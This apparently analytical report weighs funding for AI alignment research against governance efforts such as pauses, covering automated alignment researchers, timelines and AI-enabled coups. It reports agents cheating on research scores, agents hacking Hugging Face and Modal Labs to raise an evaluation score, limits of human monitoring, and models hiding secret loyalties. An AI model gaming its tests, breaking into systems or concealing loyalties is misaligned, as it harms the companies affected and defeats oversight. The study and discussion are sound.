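New groups also need time to recruit and train people. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, a source of both money and staff for AI safety, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At 25%, a workforce doubles in about three years and grows by a fifth during a ten-month takeoff. A billionaire who became alarmed in the second month could raise salaries or draw people from other fields, but would have trouble turning much of the money into competent research before the takeoff ended.

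Earlier grants do better because they produce trained researchers who can change direction at short notice. Preparedness faces a similar problem with evaluators and inspectors. But alignment, unlike preparedness, may have a substitute for human staff that a funder could buy in large quantities within days.

### Paying AI systems to do the research

Forethought suggests that hiring AI workers could be dramatically easier than hiring people. Once a system can do a job, a funder can run as many equally skilled copies as its money and computing power allow. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Moving a tenth of them to alignment would immediately add 3,000 workers, though it would be wrong to count each one as a full researcher.

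People may one day have to supervise AI systems much smarter than they are, and how to do this is an open alignment problem. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested whether AI agents could make progress on it in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They imitated the problem by having a weak language model supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97.

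The agents used 800 hours between them, roughly seven times as many as two people working eight-hour days for a week, but they were still cheap, at about $18,000 including computing power, or $22 an hour. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their best method also worked on tasks they had not practised on, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best method worked in mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it brought no significant improvement. The researchers suspect they applied it too simply, but the result is still a reason for caution about methods developed on small models.

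The strongest result so far is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip and used the score to plan its next attempt. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the agents found methods that also worked on a benchmark they had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

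Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The people worked on seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they could pick the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Still, a funder who cares about the result could buy all those attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person, so $1 million would pay for 250,000 hours of AI work or about 6,700 hours of human work. The $4 excludes the chips used for experiments. At the all-in cost of the April study, $1 million would buy about 45,000 hours of AI work.

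During a takeoff, AI systems would have to align models more capable than themselves. Chen and colleagues tried a mild version of this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and raised the model's score in an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after the full training. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples. However, the gap in ability between the two models was small, and the audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

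Money may be less useful in an actual takeoff than these prices suggest. AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so an outside foundation might have access only to older ones. The companies would also decide how much computing power went to alignment, when using it for capabilities might give them a large lead over their rivals. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could counter this with tax incentives, prizes or allocations of computing power for safety research. A foundation that wanted to pay for research done by AI during a takeoff would do well to arrange access to models and chips beforehand.

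More copies also do not always bring more ideas. When Wen and colleagues gave their agents no separate starting points, the agents quickly settled on a few similar approaches and made slower progress. In the later study, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery relied on the same basic technique. Trammell similarly suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

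A much larger experiment found the same weakness. Over 12 weeks, more than 40 researchers let 936 AI agents each lead a study, and the agents mostly chose their own questions within broad themes. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, the agents' papers scored higher than human ones for rigour and clarity, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) also found that people are still pivotal in coming up with ideas when agents build new benchmarks.

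Chen and colleagues found that starting from a human idea did not help their agents, although people had already chosen the faults and the benchmarks. Current agents are very good at raising a score that someone has defined, but much worse at deciding what to measure.

### Work that nobody can check

Choosing the measure is a large part of alignment research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AIs doing alignment research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. They focus on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a test shows about behaviour outside the test. Researchers have to rely on indirect signs because no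 one can safely give a very powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens.

Another is combining evidence that may share the same flaw. Suppose a company runs five safety tests, each with a 20% chance of passing a misaligned model. If the tests fail independently, such a model has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of passing all five. If all five depend on the same false assumption, for example that the model cannot tell when it is being tested, the chance could be close to 1 in 5. Someone who reads each test's report separately may find no mistake in any of them.

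Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by AI systems to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make errors that people wouldn't think to look for, and copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Later experiments expose errors in most sciences, but a company might discover an error in its alignment research only after releasing the model.

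A fast takeoff is a serious problem for the plan of using each generation of AI to align the next, because many generations might follow one another within months. If every safety assessment had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row were right would be only about 60%.

Current systems already need checking on easier work. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Most often, agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score. The monitors caught these cases, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. In the April study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it, bypassing the weak teacher. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that current agents are poor at finding such tricks in research. In the experiment with 936 agents,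 AI reviewers who read only the papers missed faults that showed up when somebody ran the code.

People cannot do all the checking. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week and that staff read about 50 of them. During a takeoff there would be many more records, and each might be harder to understand.

The success of automated research also changes what an early grant should buy. If AI systems can run thousands of alignment experiments during a takeoff, that work will no longer be scarce, and there is much less reason to pay people to do more of it now. Cotton-Barratt (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Three types of automated alignment work*. He separates experiments from conceptual research, which includes working out what alignment means and how to measure it, and from the engineering that makes a particular system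 more aligned. He argues that companies will automate experiments anyway, because they need many of the same skills as capability research. He therefore sees little need for others to speed this up, and gives higher priority to better measures for the automated researchers to aim at.

Bowkis and colleagues would look for ways to train AI systems on tasks that people can judge, and to predict whether the skill carries over to harder ones. They would also study how to break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Both probably contain long sequential steps, and neither has a simple score that thousands of agents could work to improve. The case for spending before a fast takeoff is strongest for these kinds of alignment work, though nobody knows whether either will succeed in time.

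### When AI arrives and how fast it then improves

"Timelines" usually refers to when AI will reach a given level of capability, while takeoff speed is how fast it improves afterwards. They affect the value of alignment funding differently because a funder can use the years before takeoff as well as any time during it.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **AI fully automates AI research by 2027** | Little time to hire beforehand, but years to train people and pay AI systems afterwards | Mostly existing researchers and methods, with very little time to spend new money |
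| **AI fully automates AI research by 2045** | Plenty of time before and after, with governments and companies probably paying for much of the work | Almost two decades for sequential research and training, then little time to adapt the results |

Forethought expects that later arrival will usually mean slower takeoff. Companies will probably automate software research before chip design and production, so an early takeoff would tend to run on software, which has the fastest feedback loop. If each advance in AI is difficult and expensive, both the arrival and the takeoff will take longer. But a fast takeoff in 2045 remains possible.

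In January 2026, Forethought compared three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Its two estimators judged a future without AI takeover to be 29% and 54% more valuable if this happened by 2035 rather than 2027. They expected a fast takeoff in 2027 to make an extreme concentration of power more likely. They also judged the 2035 future to be 55–90% more valuable than the 2045 one, mainly because they thought authoritarian governments, above all China's, would have more influence by 2045.

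The same reduction in takeover risk is therefore worth more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027. A funder who could lower the risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would have to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline to do as much good.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that threshold. They need no training, and if AI arrives soon, the risk is higher and fewer people are working to reduce it. For funders, though, talent would probably be scarcer than money on the 2027 timeline, and they would struggle to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars. A 2035 timeline would leave time to build organisations and train staff. The slower takeoff that Forethought expects in that case would also make it more likely that funders could use AI systems as human-level researchers for an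 extended period. Forethought concludes that people able to do direct work should focus on the shorter timeline and funders on something closer to 2035.

This advice suits a large fund better than a small one. A donor with $200,000 can pay a researcher who is ready to start next month, so the donor faces much the same choice as the researcher. The shortage of talent matters more to a foundation that wants to spend $2 billion.

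The comparison also leaves out how likely each date is. Suppose a foundation could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point on either timeline, but thought 2027 twice as likely as 2035. Planning for 2027 would then do more good by either estimate, because the doubled probability outweighs the 30–50% difference in value. Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect AI agents to be developing their successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028. If the companies are right, a grant that takes a year to approve and another year to staff would start producing research at about the time it is needed.

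## Paying for governance to gain research time

If companies automate AI research in 2027 or 2028, some alignment work will probably still be unfinished, especially theoretical steps that must be done in sequence. A funder who expects this can pay for more research now, or for governance that delays dangerous systems and gives researchers more time. In the earlier formula, $h$ covered governments stopping development outright. Development resumes after a delay, so the benefit of delaying is a higher $a$, the chance that alignment succeeds.

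A pause keeps companies from training more capable systems for a while, and alignment researchers continue studying the existing ones. A limit on computing power caps the size of training runs. Officials would have to keep lowering the limit, because better software gets more out of the same chips, while leaving enough computing power for safety experiments. A slower release gives outside evaluators more time with a finished model, but alignment researchers gain little if the company is already using that model to build the next one.

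AI systems may do most of the alignment research by then, which would relieve the shortage of researchers. But Carlsmith points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that these systems would still need time at each stage to make sure the next generation is safe. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

### Six months or a larger budget

In this invented example, a company is 12 months away from a system that nobody yet knows how to control. The alignment field has 1,000 researchers, who each cost $300,000 a year. Part of the remaining work is a chain of theoretical steps, which has a 50% chance of taking less than 12 months, a 20% chance of taking 12 to 18 months, and a 30% chance of taking longer. If researchers finish the chain in time, 1,000 person-years of other research give them a 40% chance of success, and each doubling of that research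 adds five percentage points.

| | Person-years of research | Chance of finishing the chain in time | Chance that alignment succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 50% | 20% |
| Budget 50% larger | 1,500 | 50% | 21.5% |
| Budget ten times as large | 10,000 | 50% | 28% |
| Six more months | 1,500 | 70% | 30% |

Hiring 500 more people for a year costs $150 million, and so does paying the existing 1,000 for another six months. Both produce the same amount of research, but the extra six months add about ten percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the new staff. A budget would have to be 16 times as large to match the delay. The example overstates the benefit of a larger budget, because it assumes that recruits are fully productive from their first day.

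The delay is better only because the steps in the chain have to be done one after another. If any number of people could share all of the work, the two options would be equally good.

A funder can't buy six months directly, only a better chance of getting them. Let $q'$ be the amount that one more dollar of policy money adds to the chance of a delay, and $\Delta a$ the amount that the delay would add to $a$. The policy dollar does more than the research dollar if

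$$q'\,\Delta a > a'$$

In the example, an extra $10 million for research adds about 0.12 percentage points to the chance of success. To match that, a $10 million campaign would have to make a six-month delay about 1.2 percentage points more likely. If people could share all of the work, the campaign would have to make the delay about eight points more likely. These figures leave out the $150 million in extra salaries that someone would have to pay if the campaign worked.

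The timing of a delay matters too. Researchers would have learned less about advanced AI from six months with GPT-4 than from six months with a system that can almost do AI research alone, and the newer system could also do much of the research. A delay is probably most useful at the last possible moment, but waiting until then also carries the greatest risk of missing the chance to delay.

### The case for moving money to policy

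The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment groups, has used this kind of argument to decide how to spend its own budget. It focused mainly on technical research from 2000 to about 2022, according to MIRI (2025). It then prioritized policy and communications over research, a change its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in January 2024 in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

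By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had concluded that a research push begun in 2017 had largely failed, and they saw little progress elsewhere on what they considered the core difficulties. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were then more capable than some of them had expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers expected AI at roughly human level within ten years.

Meanwhile, policymakers and the public took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a US Senate forum that year, the majority leader began by asking guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says the organization had become relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. Bourgon still thought policy "very unlikely to save us", but he thought every other plan he knew of was less likely to work.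 On his view, the next dollar does the most good in policy, even if policy and technical alignment will both probably fail.

MIRI wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In its communications strategy, it rejects the usual approach of bargaining for weaker laws because it believes compromise would make them ineffective. As a fallback, MIRI asks governments and companies to build an "off switch", meaning the rules, controls over computing power and procedures they would need to halt a dangerous project if they later decided to. This fallback is institutional preparedness, and it could be useful even to a government that does not want to halt anything today.

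One staff member dissented in a footnote to the strategy update. They argued that MIRI was better at research than at politics in the medium to long term, and should do technical work that supports regulation, such as finding scientifically sound ways to measure whether a system is safe. They also expected more from persuading scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI companies than from seeking substantial regulation within three years.

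MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025. That year its staff published a draft international agreement, testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons and briefed a UN scientific board, and its leaders published a bestselling book. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, though MIRI says it is not yet clear how much of this will lead to action. MIRI has since received another $10 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

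Michael Dickens reached a similar view as an outside analyst, in a 2025 report commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He believes that a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI would be the best outcome for preventing extinction, and recommends paying people to draft laws and talk to policymakers. He favours advocacy over research mainly because it gets much less money. He also thinks it has better odds, because researchers understand alignment well enough to know that they are nowhere near solving it, while it is less clear what it would take to pass good laws.

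Dickens answers several objections to slowing AI down. A delay would postpone new medicines and other benefits, but he considers that minor compared with the loss of all future generations. AI might also prevent other catastrophes, but in most estimates he cites, the risk of extinction from AI is 10 to 100 times higher than from everything else combined. Advocacy could backfire, and he admits that people he respects expect it to. He replies that nobody can pass a law without advocating for it, and that peaceful protests have tended to increase public support for their causes.

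Dickens's argument about the odds is the weakest part of his case. Because we don't know what passing a law would take, it is reasonable to give a wide range of budgets some chance of success, but the same is true of alignment, where experts disagree about how hard the problem is. He also says he has no background in policy. But one of his predictions has held up. He thought the Congress elected in 2026 had a good chance of being friendlier to regulation, and it probably will be.

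### Whether money can buy political will

MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) judge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that their draft agreement for a halt would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that no country is ready to adopt it. If a campaign can't change that, $q'$ is close to zero and the size of $\Delta a$ hardly matters.

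In the United States, public opinion is no longer the main obstacle. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, published after the November elections, Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Wiblin also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too fast and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Another national publicity campaign would be aimed at people who mostly agree already.

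President Trump is a much bigger obstacle. He called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax", according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, and he can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. The Democrats will have 56 and at least 250, so even if they all voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

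Wiblin thinks some narrower measures could win that many votes. One would require companies to secure their models against theft by China before they train more powerful ones. A company that couldn't meet the requirement quickly would have to wait, so the law might gain some research time without anybody voting for a pause. He sees weaker signs of support for mandatory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and kill switches.

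Political will also changed quickly in 2026, mostly because of events. A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off a much wider debate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours or days. Years of advocacy may have made people more ready to react this way, but nobody has measured how much of the change it explains.

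Some obstacles may be cheaper to remove than a president's opposition. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared antitrust trouble if they agreed with each other to slow down. Altman had told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. A grant for lawyers to work out how companies could lawfully coordinate on safety might therefore gain more time than a much larger publicity campaign. Lawyers can do little about the companies' other reasons for hesitating, which were Chinese competition and their planned share offerings.

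A funder can also prepare for political will that may arrive suddenly. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, an essay from September 2026, argues that a president who became alarmed about superintelligence would act as Kennedy did in the Cuban Missile Crisis, with about 15 advisers over 13 days. By contrast, the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and another two to come into force. The essay recommends preparing a rough interim deal that officials could use at once, then using the time it gains to negotiate a better one.

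### How much time each level of will could gain

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorted plans for dealing with misaligned AI by how much political will exists. At the highest level, countries agree to slow down together. Below that, the US government acts without such an agreement, and below that, only the leading company is willing to slow down. At the lowest level, a few worried employees do what they can in a company that won't slow down. They gain no time, so the best thing a funder can give them is research that makes safety measures easy enough for the company to adopt anyway.

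A single company can slow down until its rivals catch up, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It needs nobody's permission to do this, but its lead may be short when everyone is racing. A company can also drop out of the race and put more of its resources into safety research that others can use, but the remaining companies then decide what gets built.

The US government could make all American companies slow down, and the country's lead over China would then limit how long they could do so. *The scramble* puts China about six months behind the American frontier. It guesses that China would need 10 to 14 months to catch up fully if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies would no longer have new American models to learn from. If that is right, a six-month pause would use up roughly half of that time. But this is one person's guess, and stolen model weights would let China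 catch up sooner.

Losing the lead could cancel the benefit of a pause. In the invented example, a six-month pause raises the chance of success from 20% to 30%. Suppose the chance falls to 10% if a less careful developer gets ahead during the pause. The pause then helps only if the risk of losing the lead is below 50%. At a risk of 25%, the pause adds five percentage points instead of ten. To beat research, a $10 million campaign would then have to make the pause about 2.4 percentage points more likely.

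An agreement with China would avoid this problem, and Carlsmith argues that the incentives may be better than people assume. In one of his illustrations, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% chance of human extinction, compared with 60% if its rival builds it first. If the rival is racing, there is a strong case for racing too. But if both go slowly, the risk is 10%. A country that expects its rival to wait would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk by racing, which probably outweighs any advantage it could gain. Both racing and both waiting can therefore be stable outcomes, depending largely on what each country expects of the other.

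Carlsmith acknowledges that this reasoning fails if a leader doesn't believe the risk is real. Trump's view that "whoever wins with AI wins" is an example. Even so, the United States and China agreed in September to start a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. That is far from a pause, but a funder could support experts to prepare proposals for those talks.

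The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has proposed a much longer delay, which would put off superintelligence until 2040 (Axios' *First look* (2026)). Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the proposal, explains the details in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would move their AI chips into data centres that both could inspect, and raise the permitted level of capability together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts, keep those systems under heavy guard, and spend about ten years using them to solve alignment.

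Such an agreement needs technical means of checking compliance. The forecasters estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would take more than a decade to become decisive. Equipment to monitor activity inside the data centres would take another one to two years to develop. Over time, better algorithms would let people train dangerous systems on fewer chips, making hidden projects harder to find. Scher and colleagues likewise warn that advances in AI could make their proposed agreement less effective.

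*The scramble* estimates that fewer than 100 people work full-time on monitoring and verifying frontier AI. It recommends that most of them leave elaborate hardware and cryptography for later, because a crisis would bring in 100 to 1,000 times as many people. Until then, governments would rely on spies, satellites, inspectors and export records. Alexander, by contrast, has recommended grants to groups that are developing the monitoring equipment. Both could be right about different parts of the work. Many new experts can write inspection rules quickly, but if a device takes 18 months to build and test, hiring more people after a crisis begins may not speed that up much. Those slow steps need early funding, as does sequential alignment research.

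An international halt could also do harm. Carlsmith worries most that enforcing one would concentrate power over AI in a few hands or benefit authoritarian governments. TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* reports that some critics of Amodei's proposals suspect they would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. Any of these effects would lower $g$, the value of a future without takeover, even if the delay raised $a$.

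### Technical findings that lead governments to act

Governments are unlikely to order an expensive delay without evidence that a system is dangerous. Dickens suggests a law requiring companies to stop training larger systems if a specified warning sign appears, and allowing them to resume once they have put safeguards in place. Like companies' voluntary if-then commitments, such a law works only if somebody has a reliable test for the warning sign. The success of policy spending therefore depends on alignment research, including the kind that MIRI's dissenting employee wanted to continue.

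The July break-in at Hugging Face is the best recent example of a technical finding that influenced a government, though the evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI's agents broke in while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation, and they also hacked a second company, Modal Labs (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. Amodei warned in his September essay that more capable agents with a similar degree of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage (The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*).

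On September 29, Trump, who had dismissed the need for guardrails earlier that month, signed an accord on AI safety with the heads of leading AI companies. On December 3, his administration and the companies set dates for carrying it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), by the end of the year each company is to hire an external auditor and announce a process to ensure its models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's agents had accessed systems in almost exactly this way in July.

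The wording suggests that the incident shaped the government's priorities, but by then the companies' own chief executives had also issued public warnings and the administration had suffered a heavy election defeat. The accord is voluntary, and *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. California's September order on AI auditors, issued amid the same alarm, changed legal duties more directly.

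Deliberate demonstrations may persuade people less than a real incident. IANS cites experiments in which AI agents deceived people or took harmful actions when their goals conflicted, but these were simulations and don't show that systems in everyday use often behave this way. Rethink Priorities' summary of Dickens's report nevertheless lists demonstrations for decision-makers among the activities that deserve more money. MIRI supports other groups that demonstrate less dangerous capabilities, but it thinks the most worrying ones will be impossible to demonstrate until it is too late.

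The accord's auditors will soon need technical methods to determine whether a model is safe, but standard tests cannot yet do this reliably. Nat Purser, of a group that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If auditors use poor tests, they may approve a dangerous model and weaken the case for slowing down. A grant for better tests could make both the audits and any later pause more effective.

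### When policy money does more

Whether pessimism about alignment favours paying for a delay depends on how late the research will be. If researchers need another year or two and most of the remaining steps are sequential, even a short pause could make a large difference, and a funder should accept a fairly low chance of getting one. If they need several decades, a six-month pause will achieve almost nothing.

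This is why MIRI asks for an indefinite halt. Bourgon reports that two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, think people should not attempt alignment until they have found ways to increase human intelligence. A funder who agrees has to believe that advocacy can bring about a worldwide halt and sustain it for decades, which is much harder than gaining six months. The AI Futures Project considers even its own shorter agreement fragile, since arms-control treaties have often collapsed.

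Money does more for research than for governance if the main shortage is of experiments that people or AI systems can run in parallel, if no government or company is likely to slow down, or if a partial pause would probably let a more reckless developer take over. Even then, some cheap governance preparation is worthwhile, such as drafting an interim deal or getting legal advice on how companies can coordinate, because political will could appear within weeks.

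Few of these conditions justify abandoning alignment research. Carlsmith supports major efforts to slow AI down but rejects the view that the safety community should give up on technical progress, even if alignment turns out to be difficult. One commenter on MIRI's announcement feared that the new strategy would fail politically and only discourage researchers. If a campaign won a six-month pause but discouraged researchers in the process, too few people would be ready to use the time.

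## What remains to be governed if alignment is solved

Suppose researchers find a way to make AI systems reliably do what their operators want, however capable the systems become. *Alignment is not enough* calls this "value-free" alignment, because achieving it doesn't require working out what people ought to want. A stronger form of alignment would produce AI that does what humanity collectively values. Technical alignment aims for the value-free kind, so even if it succeeded completely, people would still have to decide whether to use the solution, whose orders the systems follow, and what to use the systems for.

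To see how much could depend on those decisions, split $a$, the chance of avoiding takeover, into two parts. Let $s$ be the chance that researchers find a solution, and $u$ the chance that every developer who needs the solution then uses it properly. Leaving aside the power to halt development, the value of the future is

$$V = s \times u \times g$$

With invented values of 0.95 for $s$, 0.6 for $u$ and 0.5 for $g$, the future is worth 0.285. Making the research certain to succeed would raise this only to 0.30, while making adoption certain would raise it to 0.475. Governance is then the binding constraint, meaning it limits the result so much that improving the other factors does little.

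### Getting developers to use the solution

Alignment can take computing power and staff time, delay a product's release, or leave the product able to do less. Researchers call these burdens the alignment tax or safety tax. *Alignment is not all you need* warns that companies may fail to implement a known solution properly, and that a company that slows down for safety could lose ground to a less careful one. A fast takeoff increases the tax because rivals advance further during each week of delay.

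*Safety tax functions* treats the safety tax as varying with how capable the technology is, so the tax may or may not be permanent. If researchers find a lasting solution, developers might spend heavily on safety at the capability level where systems first become dangerous and very little beyond it. If every more capable system brings new problems, they would have to keep spending a share of their resources on safety indefinitely. A temporary agreement among companies might be enough to get through a single period of high spending, but a permanent tax would require enforcement for as long as developers keep building more capable systems.

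The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways to deal with the alignment tax, the extra cost of making AI safe: making companies and governments willing to pay it, and reducing it. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* proposes reducing it by reserving expensive, very safe AI agents for tasks that could lead to catastrophe, which are fewer than 1% of the total. If a safe agent costs ten times as much to run as an ordinary one, using it for every task multiplies the bill by ten, but using it for 1% of tasks adds only 9%.

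That would work less well in an intelligence explosion. One of the most dangerous tasks would be building the next generation of AI, which might also take up much of a company's computing power. If dangerous tasks made up 30% of the work, the bill would be 3.7 times as high. The company would also need to reliably recognise dangerous tasks before an agent started them.

Some alignment methods are profitable. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* points out that companies respond to the costs and benefits they know about, so discovering a profitable safety method can change what they do. For instance, customers would pay more for an agent that never misreports its work. Companies have a strong reason to adopt such methods once they are found, so governance money is more useful for methods that are expensive and mainly protect people outside the company. It can pay for drafting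 a rule that binds all competitors, so that none fears falling behind by complying, and for training inspectors to check that companies follow it.

Nearly every developer may have to adopt an alignment solution for it to be enough. If five companies each have an independent 90% chance of using the solution properly, the chance that all five do is 59%. One failure would be disastrous only if the resulting system could do lasting damage before the other companies' aligned systems contained it, and nobody can yet predict whether it could. Frontier developers are based in several countries, so no one country's law would cover them all.

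### Whom the systems obey

Even dictators need other people to run the state and put down uprisings, and those people can desert them. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this check and let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an illegal order, delay it or tell a journalist about it. Even if alignment is solved, a head of government could replace most of them with AI systems trained to obey him personally, and would then no longer need their cooperation to carry out such orders.

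Secret loyalties would let a leader seize power even without official control of the army. Someone in charge of an AI company could train its models to serve them while appearing to serve the customer. Military robots built on those models might pass every security test and carry out a coup years later, once the army depended on them. If AI systems were designing their own successors by then, a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to the next model.

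A group could also gain power through exclusive access to the most capable systems. A few executives or officials might have superhuman help with designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, while everyone else had older models. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power between states, companies or branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink the rest. A modest lead in military research could become decisive during an intelligence explosion, and a rival that expected this might attack first.

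Solving alignment would make a loyal robot army easier to build, because its commander could trust it to follow orders. Alignment research would help more against secret loyalties, since methods for finding hidden aims in a model might also find secret loyalties. But someone would still need the right to inspect the model. Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI companies to audit their systems for secret loyalties, forbid their use in coups, and share the most capable systems with several independent groups. They also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that no single company could turn all of those systems against the state.

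MacAskill and Moorhouse would also use the written specification of how a model should behave. A company might instruct its models to obey both the US Constitution and the president. If the president then gave an order that might be unconstitutional, it would be unclear how confident a model should be that the order was unconstitutional before refusing it. A model that refuses too readily could paralyse a government in wartime, and would give the final decision to software and whoever wrote its specification, while one that hardly ever refuses offers little protection. It would be much easier to agree on a threshold before a particular president has given such an order.

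Nobody has yet used AI to stage a coup like this, so the argument rests on reasoning about what such systems would make possible. Chan and colleagues add that if AI capabilities spread quickly, rivals might keep one another in check. But spreading them also gives more people dangerous knowledge, so MacAskill and Moorhouse would give many people access to superintelligent advice but withhold certain abilities, such as designing biological weapons.

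### Decisions that are hard to reverse

Humanity would still have many decisions to make if it avoided both takeover and a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse use "grand challenge" for any development whose handling could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This threshold is fairly low, so a dictatorship that permanently took 1% of the world's resources would meet it, even though humanity would keep nearly all of its potential.

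New weapons are one example. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a large aircraft hangar could hold one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. Such swarms might be quick to build in secret, and operating a swarm currently costs much less than defending against one.

Other challenges concern laws that governments have hardly begun to write. If some AI systems turn out to deserve political rights, "one AI, one vote" would give most of the power to whichever system copied itself fastest. A country that seized the solar system's resources first could come to dominate all the others without attacking anyone or making them poorer. Materials that are scarce on Earth are far more abundant in space, and the Earth intercepts only about half a billionth of the Sun's energy.

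AI could also make a bad decision last. Every past regime has depended on supporters who might change their minds and successors with their own ideas. A regime served by AI could keep a copy of a perfectly loyal model and regularly replace its officials with fresh copies. Countries might likewise bind themselves to a treaty that machines would enforce forever, even if every party came to regret it.

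In all these cases, an aligned system would carry out a foolish decision as reliably as a wise one. Some of the challenges may never arise, and others could turn out well. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI's effect on human reasoning to be positive overall, because people will probably prefer honest models and AI could check facts and help rivals find mutually beneficial agreements. They count opportunities like these as grand challenges too, since a badly prepared society might fail to use them.

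### Losing influence without a takeover

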